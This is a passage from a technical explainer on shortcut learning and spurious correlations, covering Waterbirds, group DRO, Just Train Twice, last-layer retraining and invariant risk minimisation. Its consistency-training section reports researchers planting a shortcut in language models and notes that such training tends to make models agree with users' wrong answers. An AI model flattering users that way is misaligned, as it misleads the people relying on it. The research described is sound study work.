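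Deletion can also do real harm, even when the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) found a reason that the Stanford AI Lab explains on its blog with a small linear example. Three core features determine the outcome exactly, and they also determine a spurious feature *s*:

*y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃

*s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃

The only training record has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = *z*₃ = 0, so *y* = 2 and *s* = 1. Many rules fit a single record. The example assumes that training picks the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, which some researchers think neural networks tend to do. Without *s*, that rule is 2*z*₁, with a sum of 4. With *s*, it is *z*₁ + *s*, with a sum of only 2. Substituting the formula for *s* shows what the second rule assumes about the features that never varied in training:

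*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃

Its weight on *z*₂ is right and its weight on *z*₃ has the wrong sign. The rule without *s* gives both a weight of zero:

| New case | True outcome | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *z*₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only *z*₂ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only *z*₃ = 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Deleting *s* therefore makes predictions worse for cases that differ mainly in *z*₂ and better for those that differ mainly in *z*₃. (The blog's sentence about this example reverses the two.) The cause is too little variation in the training data, since a few records in which *z*₂ and *z*₃ changed would determine all the weights.

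Khani and Liang also tested a small neural network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Given a photograph and a column stating whether the person wore earrings, the network had to predict whether the person wore lipstick. Deleting the column lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 81%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both earrings and lipstick or neither, and rose for people who wore only one. With the column, the network had been right for only 33% of people who wore earrings but no lipstick.

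The deletion was incomplete, because earrings can also be visible in the photograph. But the experiment shows that a small change in the average can hide large, opposite changes in different groups.

According to the linear theory, a model may still use a spurious feature after it has been made statistically independent of the outcome in the training data. In the same theory, if there are two spurious features, deleting one makes the model more sensitive to the other, much as the knee X-ray networks came to rely on new cues. The proofs cover only noiseless linear models with fewer records than features.

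### The Waterbirds test

An image has no column to delete, so researchers have put more effort into changing which examples a model sees and how much each one counts. Their standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird:

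| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 95% of these images but misclassifies every image in the two small groups.

Changing the training data works well for reducing reliance on artefacts. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary networks on versions of Waterbirds with different mixes of backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background always matched the bird, 73.8% when it matched 95% of the time, and 91.9% when it matched half the time. McCoy and colleagues had similar success with text when they added sentence pairs that broke the word-overlap rule.

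New examples have to break the correlation. The breast screening study that took all its extra abnormal images from other collections created a new shortcut, because a model could then use an image's source to predict its label.

### Reweighting and balancing groups

If nobody can collect new examples, a developer can make the rare ones count for more. The steps are to label every training image with its group, then multiply each image's loss by

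weight of group *g* = total number of images / number of images in group *g*

Giving each group in Waterbirds equal total weight means counting each waterbird on land about 86 times and each landbird on land 1.4 times. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same balance by drawing images from each group equally often. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 88.0%, compared with 63.7% under ordinary training. On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, where the artefact is negation words, it was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training. The network seemed to fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

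A cruder option is to throw away images until all the groups are the same size. Idrissi and colleagues found that such simple balancing can compete with more elaborate methods if the developer tunes it carefully. For Waterbirds it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, but Kirichenko and colleagues report that it still reaches a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%.

Both methods need a group label for every training image. Balancing only the classes doesn't require group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) lists it among Idrissi and colleagues' suggestions. But it leaves much of the problem in place, because with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of each would still have the matching background.

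### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error with the error of whichever group is doing worst. It looks for the model θ that minimises

maximum over groups *g* of (average loss of θ on group *g*)

Suppose one rule classifies images by the background alone, and another uses the bird itself but misclassifies 10% of every group. The background rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%. The bird rule has an error of 10% on both measures. Ordinary training favours the background rule, while group DRO favours the bird rule.

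The training procedure gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it

1. draws an example and calculates the loss,
2. raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss is high,
3. rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1, and
4. adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight.

Group DRO, which trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst group, did not work at first. A large network can memorise its training images, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so every group's training loss is close to zero, leaving almost no loss for group DRO to reduce. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were the rare group, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group.

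Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large weights in the network. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% because it no longer fitted the rare groups well. Adding a term *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* a constant, focuses training on small groups, which are easiest to memorise. With this term and a wider search over settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%.

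Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training, so a developer who expects the backgrounds to stay the same would lose accuracy by using it. Its lead over reweighting was only about twice the statistical uncertainty on Waterbirds, but much larger on MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%).

### Just Train Twice

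Labelling every training example is expensive, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a model's mistakes to find the rare groups. A developer trains an ordinary network briefly, lists the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a new network on data that repeats those examples many times. The briefly trained network is expected to have learned little besides the shortcut, so its mistakes should mostly be examples where the shortcut fails.

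On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. The final network had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Leaving waterbirds on *water* out of the list lowered this to 80.7%, so part of the gain came from correcting the overall shortage of waterbirds.

The method still needs some group labels. Developers choose settings, such as the length of the first training run, by checking results on a validation set, a small set of examples kept out of training. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. Using a labelled set of 119 images restored it to 86.9%, but using half as many gave only 76.0%.

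### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can rely on the background and still have learned to recognise the bird. The last layer of one network, trained only on images with matching backgrounds, had given the background too much weight. The network scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

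Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size.

The new layer is a logistic regression, so training it takes minutes. Only the small set needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9%, slightly higher than group DRO's.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network has already learned. The Waterbirds networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned much of what they needed there. A harder test used networks without such pretraining, and each image had a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks.

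The researchers also had limited success in making an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. On images where shape and texture conflicted, the share of shape-based decisions rose from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on images without the usual textures had raised it to 81%.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, from Arjovsky and colleagues, uses differences between data sources in place of group labels. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals or years, and looks for a predictor Φ that minimises

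sum over environments *e* of [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

Here *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. The penalty is zero only if no such adjustment would lower the loss in any environment.

In the paper's test, networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each digit was red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network that relies on colour should be more confident in the second environment, so no single level of confidence suits both and the penalty applies. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in both.

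In the test data, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9%. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%, so removing the artefact is preferable when a developer knows what it is and can remove it cleanly. The paper did not use Waterbirds or report worst-group accuracy.

The developer does not have to identify the artefact, but its link to the label must vary between environments, so dividing the data at random would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the method works for linear models if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently. The number required grows with the number of features. They had no such proof for neural networks.

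### How the methods compare

These are the worst-group accuracies that the papers of 2019 to 2022 reported:

| Method | What needs a group label | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Reweighting groups | All training data | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | All training data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
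| Group DRO | All training data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from image networks and a BERT language model that are small by current standards. The baseline, ordinary training, also varied from 63.7% to 74.9% on Waterbirds in these papers' main comparisons, while the five remedies scored within about six points of one another. A new method can easily look impressive next to a poorly tuned baseline.

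Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) made this criticism more broadly in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including invariant risk minimisation and a version of group DRO, on seven image collections. Each collection had several sources, and they tested the networks on a source left out of training. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven collections.

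On four of the collections, it beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. That comparison is uneven, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly used larger networks than earlier researchers had. The comparison of the nine methods under the same conditions is fairer.

Their results are weaker evidence about artefacts than about new conditions in general, because in six of the seven collections the sources differ in how the images look, but probably not in how the images relate to their labels. Only the coloured digits have an artefact whose link to the label reverses. Still, Nastl and Hardt later tested methods for learning stable relationships on health, employment and other records, and also found that they did no better than ordinary training.

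Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Researchers who leave this out may have chosen the settings using the test data, which inflates the score. Just Train Twice performed far worse when tuned for average accuracy, which shows how much this choice can matter.

Retraining the last layer holds up best of these methods because it needs few labels, has only one setting to tune and starts from an ordinary network. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a later study by Izmailov and colleagues, in which ordinary training produced features about as good as those from group DRO. This suggests much of the benefit of the specialised methods comes from weighting the features differently. But group DRO did better on MultiNLI, and none of these results shows how well either method would work on today's largest models.

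### Consistency training and the restaurant reviews

Developers of language models often want methods that need no human labels. One family of such methods, consistency training, teaches a model to give similar answers when it samples an answer several times or sees a question in different forms. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether consistency training removes a planted shortcut from seven open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

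The task was to rate the sentiment of a restaurant review from 0 to 4. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not, then trained each model on about 2,000 of them. They tested the models on 4,279 reviews that did not fit this pattern, such as complaints that mentioned the ambiance. On average, the models followed the pattern anyway for about 40% of these.

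The model then underwent one of seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model wrote answers to further reviews, a procedure selected or revised those answers, and the model trained on the result. The other two trained the model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt, comparing either its outputs or its internal activity.

Reliance on the shortcut fell in 86 of 173 runs and did not fall in the other 87, which is what chance would produce. No method had a statistically significant effect. The five that used the model's own answers changed the rate by less than four percentage points on average. Matching outputs lowered it by 13 points and matching internal activity raised it by 9.5, but both effects varied too much between runs to be reliable. (The entrenchment in the title concerns a different fault, agreeing with users' wrong answers, which consistency training usually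 made worse.)

This is unsurprising, because a model can apply a shortcut consistently. If it rates a review as positive whenever the review mentions the ambiance, several answers sampled for that review will agree even when they are wrong.

The two largest models were an exception. The shortcut weakened in nine of their ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points. For the smaller models alone, the count is 77 of 163. The result for large models is promising but tentative, because the researchers tried only the five methods that use the model's own answers and ran each once per model. They had also just planted the shortcut, which may make it easier to remove than one learned during a model's original training.

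### Choosing a remedy

When the artefact is unknown, none of these training methods is a dependable remedy. Just Train Twice comes closest, but without group labels to guide its settings it did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training. The developer's time is better spent finding the artefact and gathering data from more sources. If the records state their source, developers can choose settings as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe, by leaving out each source in turn, training on the rest and averaging the scores on the sources left out. This favours models that work on new sources, though it can't expose an artefact that all the sources share.

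Labelling a known artefact can be easy. A database search finds every birth date of 1 January 1900 in seconds. With images, somebody has to look at them, which is slow when the group is rare. At the proportions in the Waterbirds training data, a person would have to check about 4,300 randomly chosen images to find 50 waterbirds on land. It is faster to check the images that a briefly trained network misclassifies. By Liu and colleagues' figures, about 260 of these mistakes would include 49 waterbirds on land. The yield was much lower on MultiNLI, where the group with the lowest accuracy made up only 2% of the mistakes.

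The developer can then retrain the last layer on some of the labelled examples and use the rest to measure worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later variant by Qiu and colleagues that needs fewer labels because it retrains the last layer on held-out examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

When every example has a group label, the developer can compare all the methods and should start with the simplest. If the artefact has its own field and reveals the outcome, the first step is to delete that field. Otherwise, balancing the groups and retraining the last layer are quick to try, and group DRO is worth the extra effort if accuracy on the worst group is still low. The choice also depends on how the model will be used, since raising worst-group accuracy often lowers average accuracy somewhat.

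Reweighting cannot help if a group is empty. The eight loan records include no customer with a placeholder date who repaid and none with a real date who defaulted. The date rule therefore predicts perfectly in the two remaining groups, and group DRO penalises it no more than ordinary training does. The lender needs new records, which it could get by having telephone clerks ask every caller for a birth date.
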